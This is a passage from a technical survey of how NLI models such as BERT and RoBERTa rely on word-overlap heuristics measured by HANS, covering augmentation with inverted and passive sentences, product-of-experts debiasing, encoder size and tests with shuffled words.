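Min and colleagues needed training sentences unlike those in HANS, so they took theirs from MNLI. A program searched MNLI's parse trees for sentences whose main clause has a subject, a verb and a single object. It skipped telephone conversations, whose trees are less reliable, and sentences with "be" or "have" as the main verb or a pronoun as subject or object. It then either swapped the subject and object, which Min and colleagues call inversion, or made the sentence passive. It kept the tense and made the verb agree with its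 new subject. Nobody checked whether the results made sense, so "The carriage made a lot of noise" became "A lot of noise made the carriage".

The program paired the new sentences in two ways. In the original-premise version, it kept the MNLI premise and altered the hypothesis. In the transformed-hypothesis version, it discarded the premise and paired the MNLI hypothesis with an altered copy of itself. The table shows both versions for one MNLI pair.

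| Transformation | Premise | Relation | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MNLI pair) | There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection | entails | This small collection contains 16 El Grecos |
| Inversion with the original premise | There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection | does not entail | 16 El Grecos contain this small collection |
| Inversion with the transformed hypothesis | This small collection contains 16 El Grecos | does not entail | 16 El Grecos contain this small collection |
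| Passive with the original premise | There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection | entails | 16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection |
| Passive with the transformed hypothesis, same meaning | This small collection contains 16 El Grecos | entails | 16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection |
| Passive with the transformed hypothesis, roles reversed | This small collection contains 16 El Grecos | does not entail | This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos |
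| Random shuffling | are collection small El this in 16 There Grecos | random label | collection This Grecos El small 16 contains |

Inversion with the original premise works only on pairs labelled "entailment", because the program can't determine the new label if the original hypothesis didn't follow from the premise. A passive has the same meaning as its active sentence, so with the original premise it keeps the MNLI pair's label, whatever that is. With the transformed hypothesis, the MNLI label doesn't matter, and the program could use any suitable sentence, even one from outside an entailment corpus.

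The shuffled pairs are a control. They have random labels, so they might teach a model that it can't infer anything once word order is gone. If they had worked as well as the other sets, grammatical transformations would have been unnecessary.

Each augmentation set came in sizes of 101, 405 and 1,215 pairs. Inversion with the original premise could supply at most 1,215 pairs, and 405 pairs are about 0.1% of MNLI's training set. Min and colleagues added one set at a time to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT with five random seeds, or fifteen for inversion with the transformed hypothesis. They used the 100 earlier runs as the baseline.

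### Results for each augmentation set

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at about 84% with every set. The table shows average accuracy on the non-entailed cases in HANS's lexical overlap group, where the baseline is 28%.

| Added pairs | 101 pairs | 405 pairs | 1,215 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, original premise | 7% | 40% | 44% |
| Inversion, transformed hypothesis | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| Passives, original premise | 23% | 35% | 54% |
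| Passives, transformed hypothesis | 41% | 43% | 31% |
| Only the passives labelled "entailment" | 30% | 20% | 29% |
| Only the passives labelled "non-entailment" | 36% | 45% | 39% |
| Inversion and passives, original premise | 42% | 25% | 36% |
| Inversion and passives, transformed hypothesis | 32% | 64% | 71% |
| Random shuffling | 26% | 19% | 35% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because an average of five baseline runs has a standard error of about 5 points on these pairs. Min and colleagues also drew each set only once, so an unusual sample of sentences would have affected all the runs that used it.

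Inversion with the transformed hypothesis still stands out. Adding 101 of these pairs to the training data raised the share of subject-object swaps in HANS that BERT rejected from 19% to 53%, and adding 405 or more raised it to 100%. Tripling the set from 405 to 1,215 pairs made little further difference.

The original-premise version probably did worse because its pairs seldom contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. In the El Greco example, the word "contain" appears in the hypothesis but not in the premise. A model can reject such a pair because of the new word and still accept every hypothesis whose words all occur in the premise. In the transformed-hypothesis version, the two sentences have the same words apart from changes such as "contains" to "contain", so the model has to rely on some other difference to reject the pair.

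BERT also improved on constructions that were not in the augmentation set. After training on 1,215 inversions, it rejected 83% of the non-entailed relative clause pairs, compared with 33% before. In one such pair, the premise is "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" and the hypothesis is "The banker called the tourists". Accuracy rose from 41% to 89% on prepositional phrases and from 45% to 81% on conjunctions. The vocabulary differs too, since HANS is about judges and senators and the MNLI sentences cover many topics. These results give the missed connection hypothesis its strongest support.

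The benefit was much smaller for the other two heuristics. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 5% to 23% for the subsequence heuristic and from 13% to 18% for the constituent heuristic. The small gain on the constituent pairs is less surprising, since training on inversions doesn't show a model how words such as "unless" and "probably" affect entailment.

### Why passives helped less

Adding passive sentences helped much less. Min and colleagues attribute this to the word "by", which may lead a model to use word order but doesn't appear in most HANS sentences.

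A simpler reason may be that a passive hypothesis made from an active premise contains new words, "is" and "by", so the lexical overlap heuristic doesn't apply to it. A model can learn all the added passives, including the ones with reversed roles, and none of them will contradict the heuristic. The HANS test pairs run in the opposite direction, from a passive premise to an active hypothesis, so every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise.

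The results for passives with only one label support this. Averaged over the three sizes, passives labelled "entailment" gave 26%, about the same as no augmentation, and those labelled "non-entailment" gave 40%. If passives made BERT more sensitive to syntax in general, one might expect the entailed ones to help too. The small gain seems to come mostly from the extra non-entailment examples. The 54% for passives with the original premise doesn't fit this account or the one about "by", and may partly be due to chance in that sample.

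Adding passive sentences to the training data did not improve BERT's score even on HANS's non-entailed passives. BERT scored 1% without augmentation, 1% with 1,215 added passives and 13% with 1,215 added inversions.

Combining the two transformations was slightly less effective than inversion alone. But Min and colleagues kept the total size constant by discarding half of the combined pairs, so the large combined set contained only about 600 inversions. Training on that set gave a score of 71%, the same as training on 405 inversions without any passives. The passives probably did no harm beyond reducing the number of inversions in the set.

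Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018) had earlier got much better results with passives in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, but they used far more of them, adding about 130,000 passives and 39,000 reversed passives to SNLI. For instance, their program turned the hypothesis "A woman is using a large umbrella" into the entailed "A large umbrella is being used by a woman" and the contradicted "A woman is being used by a large umbrella". They tested Decomposable Attention, ESIM and an early OpenAI transformer language model before and after the additional training.

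| Model | Passives | Reversed passives | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 83% → 73% | 1% → 50% | 4% → 14% |
| ESIM | 81% → 87% | 1% → 98% | 3% → 62% |
| Transformer language model | 84% → 89% | 5% → 99% | 0% → 75% |

The 98% and 99% are less impressive than they look, because a reversed sentence can be implausible on its own, as when an umbrella uses a woman. Kim and colleagues trained another model on the hypotheses alone, and it got 96% of the reversed passives right. McCoy and colleagues had chosen the words in HANS to rule out this shortcut.

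The last column comes from a test that is harder to solve this way. It uses claims about people from FEVER, a collection of statements to check against Wikipedia, and swaps two names, as in "Lola Lane's name was taken from Lois Lane's name". A model that saw only the hypothesis got 16% of these right. ESIM and the transformer both improved a lot, although the 3,154 added swaps made up less than 1% of the training data. The test had only 69 pairs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Kim and colleagues also tested each model on the same kind of change they had added to its training data, so their results can't show whether learning one construction helps with another.

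### More answers of "non-entailment"

The inversions that Min and colleagues added all had the same label, so a model could improve on the non-entailed half of HANS just by answering "non-entailment" more often. BERT may have done this, since its accuracy fell from 96% to 77% on the entailed lexical overlap pairs and from 100% to 67% on entailed passives. Its overall HANS score rose only from 57% to 62%.

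The earlier notation helps to separate the two effects. If a is the accuracy on entailed pairs and b the accuracy on non-entailed pairs, a model rejects a share b of the non-entailed pairs and a share 1 − a of the entailed ones. The difference is

$$b-(1-a)=a+b-1$$

If a model's rejection rate rises equally for both kinds of pair, the difference between the two rates stays the same. It grows only if the model gets better at telling the two kinds apart. The table shows the figures before and after training on 1,215 inversions.

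| HANS pairs | Non-entailed, correct | Entailed, correct | Difference in rejection rates, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap | 28% → 73% | 96% → 77% | 24 → 50 |
| Prepositional phrases | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% | 41 → 75 |
| Relative clauses | 33% → 83% | 99% → 89% | 32 → 72 |
| Conjunctions | 45% → 81% | 83% → 66% | 28 → 47 |
| Passives | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% | 1 → −20 |
| All subsequence | 5% → 23% | 99% → 85% | 4 → 8 |
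| All constituent | 13% → 18% | 99% → 97% | 12 → 15 |

For the lexical overlap pairs overall, the difference doubled, which means much of the improvement is real. For the subsequence pairs, most of the improvement came from BERT rejecting more hypotheses, including valid ones. It correctly rejected 50% of pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" with "The managers heard the secretary", up from 2%. But it also began to reject valid hypotheses that cut off the end of the premise, including 29% of pairs like "The artists avoided the actors that performed" with "The artists avoided the actors", up from 1%.

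BERT got worse at passives after training on inversions. It labeled 33% of the entailed passives as non-entailment, but only 13% of the non-entailed ones. A plausible explanation is that it had partly learned to treat a reversed order of nouns as a sign of non-entailment, which is correct for every inversion in its training set. This rule fails on passives because "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", where the nouns change places, while "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't entail "The senators helped the managers", where the nouns keep the same order.

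That rule can't be all that BERT learned. BERT still accepted two thirds of the entailed passives and 76% of pairs like "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" with "The judges saw the athlete", where the order also changes. It also rejected most pairs like the relative clause example with the banker and the tourists, even though the two nouns keep their order.

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, studied the same risk with sequences of ten numbers instead of sentences. The correct label depended on a pattern, such as whether the first number equals the last. In the initial training data, the number 2 appeared in every sequence with the pattern and in no others, so a small recurrent network could label the sequences correctly from the 2 alone. The researchers then added counterexamples, including sequences with a 2 but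 without the pattern, which correspond to sentence pairs with overlapping words but no entailment. When counterexamples made up less than about 1% of the data, the network tended to learn another rule based on the 2 instead of the pattern.

Min and colleagues' sets are also well below 1% of MNLI. But Jha and colleagues could tell that their network had merely changed its rule because the difference between two of its answer rates stayed flat, and the corresponding difference for BERT doubled on the lexical overlap pairs. BERT probably had an advantage over their network. Jha and colleagues found that counterexamples work better when the right feature is easy to extract from the input, and pretraining may already have made subjects and objects easy for BERT to find.

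This risk has appeared in practice. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* describes an attempt to give BERT the missing information directly, by adding to each sentence a graph of who did what to whom. Without the graphs, BERT answered "entailment" for 95% of HANS. With them, it answered "non-entailment" for about 87%, and its overall accuracy fell from 52% to 47% or 49%, depending on the graph format. A test on only the non-entailed pairs would have made the graphs look like a large improvement.

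Including some entailed examples in the augmentation set may prevent the shift. Min and colleagues' best overall HANS score, 65%, came from the combined set of 405 pairs, in which some passives are labeled "entailment". With that set, BERT correctly labeled 64% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs and still 92% of the entailed ones.

### What the two hypotheses explain

The missed connection hypothesis fits the results for subjects and objects in active sentences well. It's hard to see how 405 noisy examples could teach BERT English word order from scratch, let alone its role in relative clauses, which the examples don't contain. BERT can also learn to reject most swaps from MNLI alone if it trains for longer, which suggests that it already had the information. Min and colleagues conclude that augmentation led BERT to use abstract syntactic representations. The results for passives suggest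 a more modest conclusion, that BERT became sensitive to word order but used syntax to interpret it only in some constructions.

Neither transformation taught BERT to handle passives, so Min and colleagues think they may be a case of representational inadequacy. This is possible, but the experiment doesn't test it well. None of the added pairs was designed to have a passive premise and an active hypothesis, and the inversions encouraged BERT to associate reversed nouns with non-entailment. When McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on HANS-style passives with both labels, it got nearly all of them right. It may only have memorised the two templates, but it could evidently tell them apart. A better test would train BERT on passive premises from ordinary text, each paired with a correct and a reversed active hypothesis, and then evaluate it on HANS.

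### Grammar-based and human-written changes

Min and colleagues' program could handle only simple transitive sentences. Li, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, used a detailed English grammar that linguists had developed over more than twenty years. Their program parses a sentence into a representation of its meaning, changes that representation, and generates every sentence the grammar allows for the new meaning. GPT-2, a language model, then picks the most natural one. The program can change tense, add "may" or "not", form questions and passives, swap subjects and objects, and produce sentences like "It is Alice who is driving a car". It succeeded on both sentences in about a fifth of SNLI and MNLI pairs.

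The training experiments included passives but not swaps. RoBERTa-large already got 91% of the passives right without augmentation, and 92% with it. The test was easy because the program had put both the premise and the hypothesis into the passive. Their words still match up as before and the label stays the same, so a model doesn't need to know how passives relate to active sentences.

The large gains came from other changes. When the premise described what may happen instead of what is happening, accuracy rose from 15% to 99%. When the premise was in the future tense and the hypothesis in the past, it rose from 5% to 99%. Under the rules that Li and colleagues used, the correct label for all these pairs is "neutral", and they acknowledge that the model may just have learned to answer "neutral" whenever a pair contains such a change. Three experts agreed with only 76% of the labels that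 the rules had changed. Still, the model could combine what it had learned. On pairs with both a change of tense and passive sentences, a combination not in its training data, accuracy rose from 7% to 95%.

People can write counterexamples too, by editing a sentence just enough to change the label. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that training on such edits was no more useful than training on the same amount of ordinary data, and could make models less robust on challenge sets. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) offers the explanation that if the edits change only one of the relevant features, such as the verb, the model may learn to rely on that feature and fail to learn the others. This could explain BERT's trouble with passives after training on inversions,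 which varied the order of the nouns but never the voice of the verb.

### Augmentation with language models since 2025

Language models can easily produce new pairs in large numbers. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) used a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write 1.8 million MNLI-style pairs, then used samples of them to train a classifier based on the same model. The synthetic pairs reproduced MNLI's bias. Complete overlap was about twice as common as in MNLI, and roughly nine in ten pairs with complete overlap were entailments in both datasets.

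Training on these pairs didn't consistently make the classifier worse on HANS, as Zhang and Pavlick had expected, but in most settings it helped less or did more harm than training on the same number of original MNLI pairs. They also built a deliberately biased set in which every entailed pair had complete overlap and no other pair did. Training on this set lowered accuracy on non-entailed overlap cases towards zero. More data of the usual kind therefore doesn't replace the few hundred counterexamples that helped BERT.

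A language model can also write counterexamples. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, first searched SNLI for phrases that reveal the label, such as "nobody is", which occurs only in contradictions. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the premises of pairs with these phrases so that the same hypothesis received a different label, and two models checked the results. After training on a mixture of these pairs and ordinary ones, ELECTRA-Small, a small encoder, labelled both the original and the rewritten pair correctly in 81.0% of cases, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs was 88.4%, a point below the original model's. The rewriting changes the words of the premise, for example from "jumps" to "swims underwater", so the gain does not measure sensitivity to word order. But half of the mixture consists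 of the rewritten pairs and their originals, so each hypothesis in that half appears with two different labels, which guards against the kind of shift that inversions caused in BERT.

*Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial, 2025) examines a question closer to Min and colleagues', with larger models and other constructions. "She hammered the metal flat" and "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" have the same grammatical form, but the hammering made the metal flat, while the burying didn't make the scholars alive. The researchers used templates to generate thousands of entailment examples for each of eight constructions, and fine-tuned two models with about eight billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. For each construction, the training and test examples had no verbs in common.

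On a separate, hand-written test of the same eight constructions, Llama improved from 57% to 66% and Mistral from 49% to 63%. On a harder test, with sentences that look like one construction but have the meaning of another, Llama rose only from 33% to 39% and Mistral from 36% to 37%. Guessing gives 33% on this test, and people score 83%. Mackintosh and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface cues and don't learn what the constructions mean. The training data may be part of the reason. When one of the researchers checked 100 examples, many were trivial, with an entailed hypothesis that nearly repeated the premise or a contradicted one that could be recognized from a single word of opposite meaning. A model can learn to label such examples without using the construction.

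## Changing the training method or the encoder instead of the data

Augmentation works only if someone knows which pairs are missing and can produce them. Several groups instead left MNLI as it is and changed how much a model learns from each pair. Giving little weight to the pairs that the overlap heuristic already gets right would let the few exceptions influence training more.

### Training alongside a model that knows only the shortcut

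Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, begin by training a deliberately weak model. It receives five numbers about each pair, such as the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise, and never sees the sentences themselves. They then train the main model, for example BERT, in combination with the finished weak model. If p holds the main model's probabilities for the labels and b holds the weak model's, the combined prediction is

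$$\hat{p}=\text{softmax}(\log p+\log b)$$

This amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the results to sum to one. Researchers call the combination a product of experts. Training uses the error of the combined prediction to adjust only the main model, which makes predictions alone at test time.

Suppose ten training pairs have complete overlap, and nine are entailments and one is not, which is close to the ratio in MNLI. The weak model can't distinguish them, so it gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 every time. If the main model gives each label 0.5, the products are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for "entailment" and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for "non-entailment", which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1.

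The loss on a pair is −ln of the probability the model gives the correct label. The table shows the average loss over the ten pairs for three main models.

| What the main model does | Loss when trained alone | Loss when trained with the weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives "entailment" 0.5 for every pair | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Follows overlap and gives "entailment" 0.9 for every pair | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Uses syntax and gives the correct label 0.9 for every pair | 0.11 | 0.08 |

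A model trained alone can halve its loss by learning the heuristic. When the main model is trained in combination with the weak model, learning the heuristic increases the loss, because the weak model already supplies that information and repeating it only adds to the overconfidence. The main model can reduce the loss only by learning what distinguishes the exception.

The sizes of the corrections show the same thing, since each is proportional to the total probability that the combined prediction gives to the wrong labels. For the undecided model, this is 0.1 on each of the nine entailed pairs and 0.9 on the exception, so the nine small pushes towards "entailment" exactly cancel the one large push away from it.

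Clark and colleagues had to know about the overlap bias to choose the five numbers. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) does not require this knowledge. It trains an ordinary weak learner on the task, so that the learner picks up whatever shortcuts the data contain, and then combines the learner with the main model in the same way.

### Letting the model decide when to trust the shortcut

The product is justified if, among pairs with the same label, the weak model's features are unrelated to everything else in the pair. Clark and colleagues tested a case where this is false by adding a hint about the label to the MNLI hypotheses, along with a second mark that showed whether the hint was reliable or random. The weak model received only the hint, while the main model received both. When the hint was random, the main model learned to subtract the weak model's prediction from its own. On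 new pairs, it then gave the hinted label a probability of 22.5%, whereas a model that ignored the hint would have given it about 33%.

Their remedy, Learned-Mixin, multiplies log b by a weight g(x) that the main model computes for each pair:

$$\hat{p}=\text{softmax}(\log p+g(x)\log b)$$

With this weight, the probability of the hinted label was 34.5%. But the main model can set g to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. Another version, Learned-Mixin +H, adds a penalty that discourages this. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using test results, so this version's scores are somewhat optimistic.

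On HANS, BERT scored 62.4% after ordinary training, 67.9% with the product of experts, 64.0% with Learned-Mixin and 66.2% with the penalty. A simpler method did best, at 69.2%. It multiplies each training pair's loss by one minus the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label, so pairs that the weak model labels correctly from word overlap have little effect on training. None of these methods lowered the MNLI score by more than 1.3 points. A recurrent model similar to ESIM improved only from 50.6% to 53.7%, perhaps because it had no pretrained knowledge of syntax.

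### Training again on forgotten examples

*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) looks for useful pairs by tracking a weak model's predictions during training. A training pair is forgettable if the model labels it correctly at some point and later gets it wrong, or never gets it right. For a model that averages word vectors and so ignores word order, 63,390 MNLI pairs were forgettable. Entailed pairs have more word overlap than the others in the full training set, but less among the forgettable pairs.

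After BERT was fine-tuned on all of MNLI, fine-tuning it again on the forgettable pairs alone raised its HANS accuracy from 62.9% to 70.5% and lowered its MNLI accuracy from 84.4% to 83.1%. Using 63,390 random pairs in the second round instead raised HANS accuracy to only 63.6%. BERT trained only on the forgettable pairs, without the first round, scored 55.4% on HANS and 68.2% on MNLI.

Some of this gain comes from a change of threshold. Before the second stage, BERT could already distinguish entailed from non-entailed HANS pairs to some degree, but only with a very high probability threshold for "entailment". After the second stage, the usual threshold of 0.5 worked best. This fits the missed connection hypothesis that BERT has the information but doesn't use it.

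### The 2019 methods by label

Overall scores don't show whether a method merely produces more "non-entailment" answers. Min and colleagues broke down several of the 2019 results by label. The table gives percent accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs. The last three columns show the difference in rejection rates between non-entailed and entailed pairs, calculated as before.

| Training of BERT | Overlap, entailed | Overlap, non-entailed | Difference, overlap | Difference, subsequence | Difference, constituent |
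|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96 | 28 | 24 | 4 | 12 |
| "Learned-Mixin +H" | 68 | 77 | 45 | 29 | 41 |
| Product of experts | 94 | 62 | 56 | 15 | 28 |
| Forgettable pairs of a recurrent model | 77 | 82 | 59 | 32 | 54 |
| 1,215 added inversions | 77 | 73 | 50 | 8 | 15 |

The row for Learned-Mixin +H is probably mislabelled. Its six HANS scores average 69%, which matches Clark and colleagues' result for reweighting, while they report 66% for Learned-Mixin +H. Whichever method it was, it rejected 77% of the non-entailed overlap pairs but also 32% of the entailed ones. Mahabadi and Henderson's version of the product of experts rejected fewer non-entailed pairs but hardly any entailed ones, so it separated the two kinds better.

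These methods did about as well as adding inversions on overlap pairs, and much better on subsequence and constituent pairs. A weak model that relies on overlap makes mistakes on every kind of exception, so these methods emphasise all of them, whereas inversions illustrate only one kind.

The rows are not strictly comparable. Clark and colleagues and Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues started from ordinary BERT models that scored above 62% on HANS, while the ordinary model in the table scored 57%. The results for forgettable pairs average 74%, but the revised version of Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' paper gives 70.4% for the same method.

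### Product of experts with automatically found shortcuts

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) retested the product of experts with a weak model that was not designed by hand. They gave GPT-4o unlabelled MNLI pairs, and it generated 625 surface patterns, each written as a line of code. One pattern is that the two sentences share more than half of the shorter one's words. After removing duplicates and faulty code, the researchers kept the ten patterns with the strongest and most useful statistical links to a label.

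A pattern can predict the label without influencing the model, so the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite pairs to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label, then measured how the model's answer changed. Removing one of the overlap patterns lowered BERT's probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points. These figures are upper limits because the rewriting often removed several patterns at once. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six.

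The weak model then received only these ten patterns. None of them depends on word order, so the model had no information about it. The table gives HANS accuracy in percent, as the mean and standard deviation over three seeds.

| HANS pairs | BERT, ordinary | BERT, product of experts | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-entailed, lexical overlap | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 54.3 ± 18.9 | 80.5 ± 5.5 | 88.4 ± 2.9 |
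| Non-entailed, subsequence | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 15.3 ± 2.7 | 30.2 ± 6.7 | 36.4 ± 5.1 |
| Non-entailed, constituent | 5.3 ± 0.9 | 29.0 ± 1.9 | 40.7 ± 4.4 | 52.0 ± 4.4 |
| All pairs | 52.4 ± 1.7 | 63.8 ± 4.1 | 74.5 ± 1.4 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |

The three BERT runs with the product of experts scored 51%, 75% and 37% on the non-entailed overlap pairs. The improvement over ordinary training is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain because the mean of 54.3% has a standard error of 11 points. Accuracy dropped little on the entailed pairs, which make up the other half of HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava report accuracy above 97% on these pairs, though their overall scores imply about 95% for BERT.

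They also built weak models from simpler statistics about single words, and BERT then scored about 40% on the non-entailed overlap pairs. But they ran this comparison with only one seed, and runs of their own method scored both above and below 40%.

Their ordinary BERT model scored below the 28% average of the 100 earlier runs. It processed 1,024 pairs per update, so five passes through MNLI took only about 1,900 updates, which may have been too little training.

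### Larger encoders and longer training

Ordinary RoBERTa beat BERT trained with the product of experts by a wide margin on every group of non-entailed pairs, so the choice of encoder can matter more than the fine-tuning method. RoBERTa has nearly the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained more thoroughly.

*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) compared both encoders, each in two sizes, after one and six passes through MNLI. The figures are median percentages over six runs on the lexical overlap pairs of HANS. The last column again gives the difference in rejection rates.

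| Encoder | Passes | MNLI | Entailed | Non-entailed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 5.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 18.7 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 50.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 74.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 81.2 |
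| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 92.0 |

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap by subtracting accuracy on non-entailed pairs from accuracy on entailed pairs, so random guessing would get the ideal score of zero. Longer training lowered BERT-base's score from 93.7 to 18.5, mostly because the model rejected more pairs of both kinds, and it remained close to guessing. The other three encoders got better at telling the two kinds apart. RoBERTa-base went from rejecting a tenth of the non-entailed pairs to rejecting three quarters, while its accuracy on entailed pairs fell by only 1.4 points.

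BERT-base can do better than this with a different training setup. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, trained the same architecture with two programs. It averaged 54% on all of HANS with one and 69% with the other, while MNLI accuracy was 84% with both. An improvement of a few points over a published BERT score may therefore come from the training program rather than the method under test.

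Bhargava and colleagues also report three strategies that failed:

- They encoded the premise and the hypothesis separately, hoping that the model would learn more abstract patterns if it couldn't match individual words. BERT-base scored 51% on HANS.
- They tried to remove from BERT's final vector whatever a simple word-based model could capture. HANS accuracy was again 51%, and MNLI accuracy dropped to 56%.
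- They froze the pretrained weights and trained small added networks called adapters, to protect what the encoder knew about language. RoBERTa-large scored 76%, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Increasing the encoder's size improved scores, but only above a threshold. Four small versions of BERT, with 4 to 42 million parameters, all scored between 50% and 52%, while BERT-large scored 72%. ALBERT-base, which reuses the same weights in every layer, scored 67% with only 11 million parameters, so parameter count doesn't fully explain the differences.

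Larger encoders probably learn more from MNLI's few exceptions. Bhargava and colleagues cite an earlier finding that longer fine-tuning stops helping when the HANS-like pairs are removed from MNLI. Bandel and colleagues suspect that the ability to learn from exceptions comes from pretraining. They compared how well the base and large versions of each encoder predicted words in unseen text. The large versions were 4% to 8% better on typical sentences and 15% to 33% better on improbable ones.

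Larger encoders have not solved the same problem for paraphrases. After six passes through the Quora pairs, RoBERTa-large still misclassified 76% of the non-paraphrase pairs in PAWS as paraphrases, and ELECTRA-large, another encoder, misclassified 58%.

### Simple sentences that strong encoders get wrong

A high HANS score doesn't guarantee that a model can connect subjects with the right predicates. In *Simple but Challenging*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested BERT, RoBERTa and the newer encoder DeBERTa on sentences such as "The apple is expensive and the orange is sweet". Given this sentence, the apple may or may not be sweet, so the correct label for "The apple is sweet" is "neutral". No model labeled more than 35.4% of such pairs correctly, although the best scored 98.5% on the lexical overlap pairs of HANS.

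BERT and RoBERTa tended to answer "entailment", and they judged that the same premise contradicts "The apple is not sweet". When the premise ended with "the orange is not sweet", they correctly attached "not" to "sweet" but wrongly concluded that the apple is not sweet.

DeBERTa mostly answered "contradiction", which is a different error. That answer would count as correct on HANS, which merges "neutral" and "contradiction". The models also labelled "The apple is expensive" and "The banana is expensive" as a contradiction. This may reflect how people annotated the training data, where two sentences usually describe the same scene, as in the example of the boat sinking in two different oceans.

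Every correct answer in the test is "neutral", so a model that always gave that answer would score 100%. To repair the models, Luo and colleagues therefore added 6,000 similar pairs with all three labels to the training data. Accuracy rose to nearly 100%. They then joined ordinary MNLI and SNLI sentences in the same way and mixed up their subjects and predicates. The original models got more than 85% of these wrong, and the added training raised accuracy by up to 57 points.

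### Adding a graph of the meaning

A model that has trouble working out who did what to whom could be given that information as an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph that links each verb to its participants. In the AMR for "The judge paid the actor", one arrow from "pay" marks the judge as the payer, and another marks the actor as the person paid. Swapping the subject and object exchanges these roles, while putting the sentence in the passive should leave them unchanged.

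As the previous section described, *When Does Meaning Backfire?* found that adding such graphs to BERT's input made it reject most HANS pairs. The results imply that the model given the graphs as text accepted about 10% of the entailed pairs and 16% of the non-entailed ones, so most of the pairs it accepted were not entailed.

A model trained on the graphs alone had the opposite bias, answering "entailment" for 98% of HANS and scoring 51%. (One sentence in the paper's appendix gives the 98% as "non-entailment", but the tables and main text give it as "entailment".) The graphs of a swapped pair contain the same nouns and verb, so a model can rely on overlap between graphs as it does with sentences. The graphs included information about roles, but training on MNLI still didn't require the model to use it.

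The study also gave the graphs to GPT-4o without further training. Its HANS accuracy rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI accuracy fell from 91% to 75%. The paper attributes both changes to a greater tendency to reject entailment. The graphs make small differences between similar sentences more visible, which helps on HANS, but they also make paraphrases look unrelated.

On HANS, however, most of the additional rejections must have been correct. GPT-4o rejected 1,759 more pairs with the graphs than without them, and its five-point gain on 30,000 pairs means about 1,500 more correct answers. On MNLI, it rejected 2,274 more pairs, most of them wrongly.

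## Randomly shuffled sentences, at test time and in pretraining

A model that relies on word order should have trouble with randomly shuffled sentences. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha et al.) found that models trained on MNLI often give a shuffled pair the same label as the original. For example, RoBERTa-large correctly labels the premise "He and his associates weren't operating at the level of metaphor" as contradicting a hypothesis that is nearly the same sentence without the negation. It gives the same label when both sentences are shuffled and the premise begins "his at and metaphor the of were He". A model doesn't need word order for this pair, because only the premise contains "n't".

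### One hundred shuffles of each pair

Sinha and colleagues shuffled the premise and the hypothesis of each test pair separately, 100 times, and never left a word in its original place. They skipped pairs in which either sentence had fewer than six words, which left 6,655 of the 9,815 pairs in MNLI's matched development set.

A shuffled pair has no true label of its own, so "correct" here means the official label of the original pair. Let $s_i$ be the share of the shuffles of pair i that the model labels correctly. For any threshold x, the permutation acceptance is

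$$\Omega_x=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } s_i>x}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Sinha and colleagues report two versions of this measure and two averages:

- Ω_max is the share of pairs for which at least one shuffle gets the correct label.
- Ω_rand is the share of pairs for which more than a third of the shuffles do.
- P^c is the average of $s_i$ over the pairs that the model labels correctly in normal order.
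- P^f is the average of $s_i$ over the pairs that the model gets wrong in normal order but right in at least one shuffle.

Suppose a test has five pairs, with ten shuffles of each.

| Pair | Correct in normal order? | Shuffles with the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | Yes | 8 of 10 |
| 3 | Yes | 3 of 10 |
| 4 | No | 2 of 10 |
| 5 | No | 0 of 10 |

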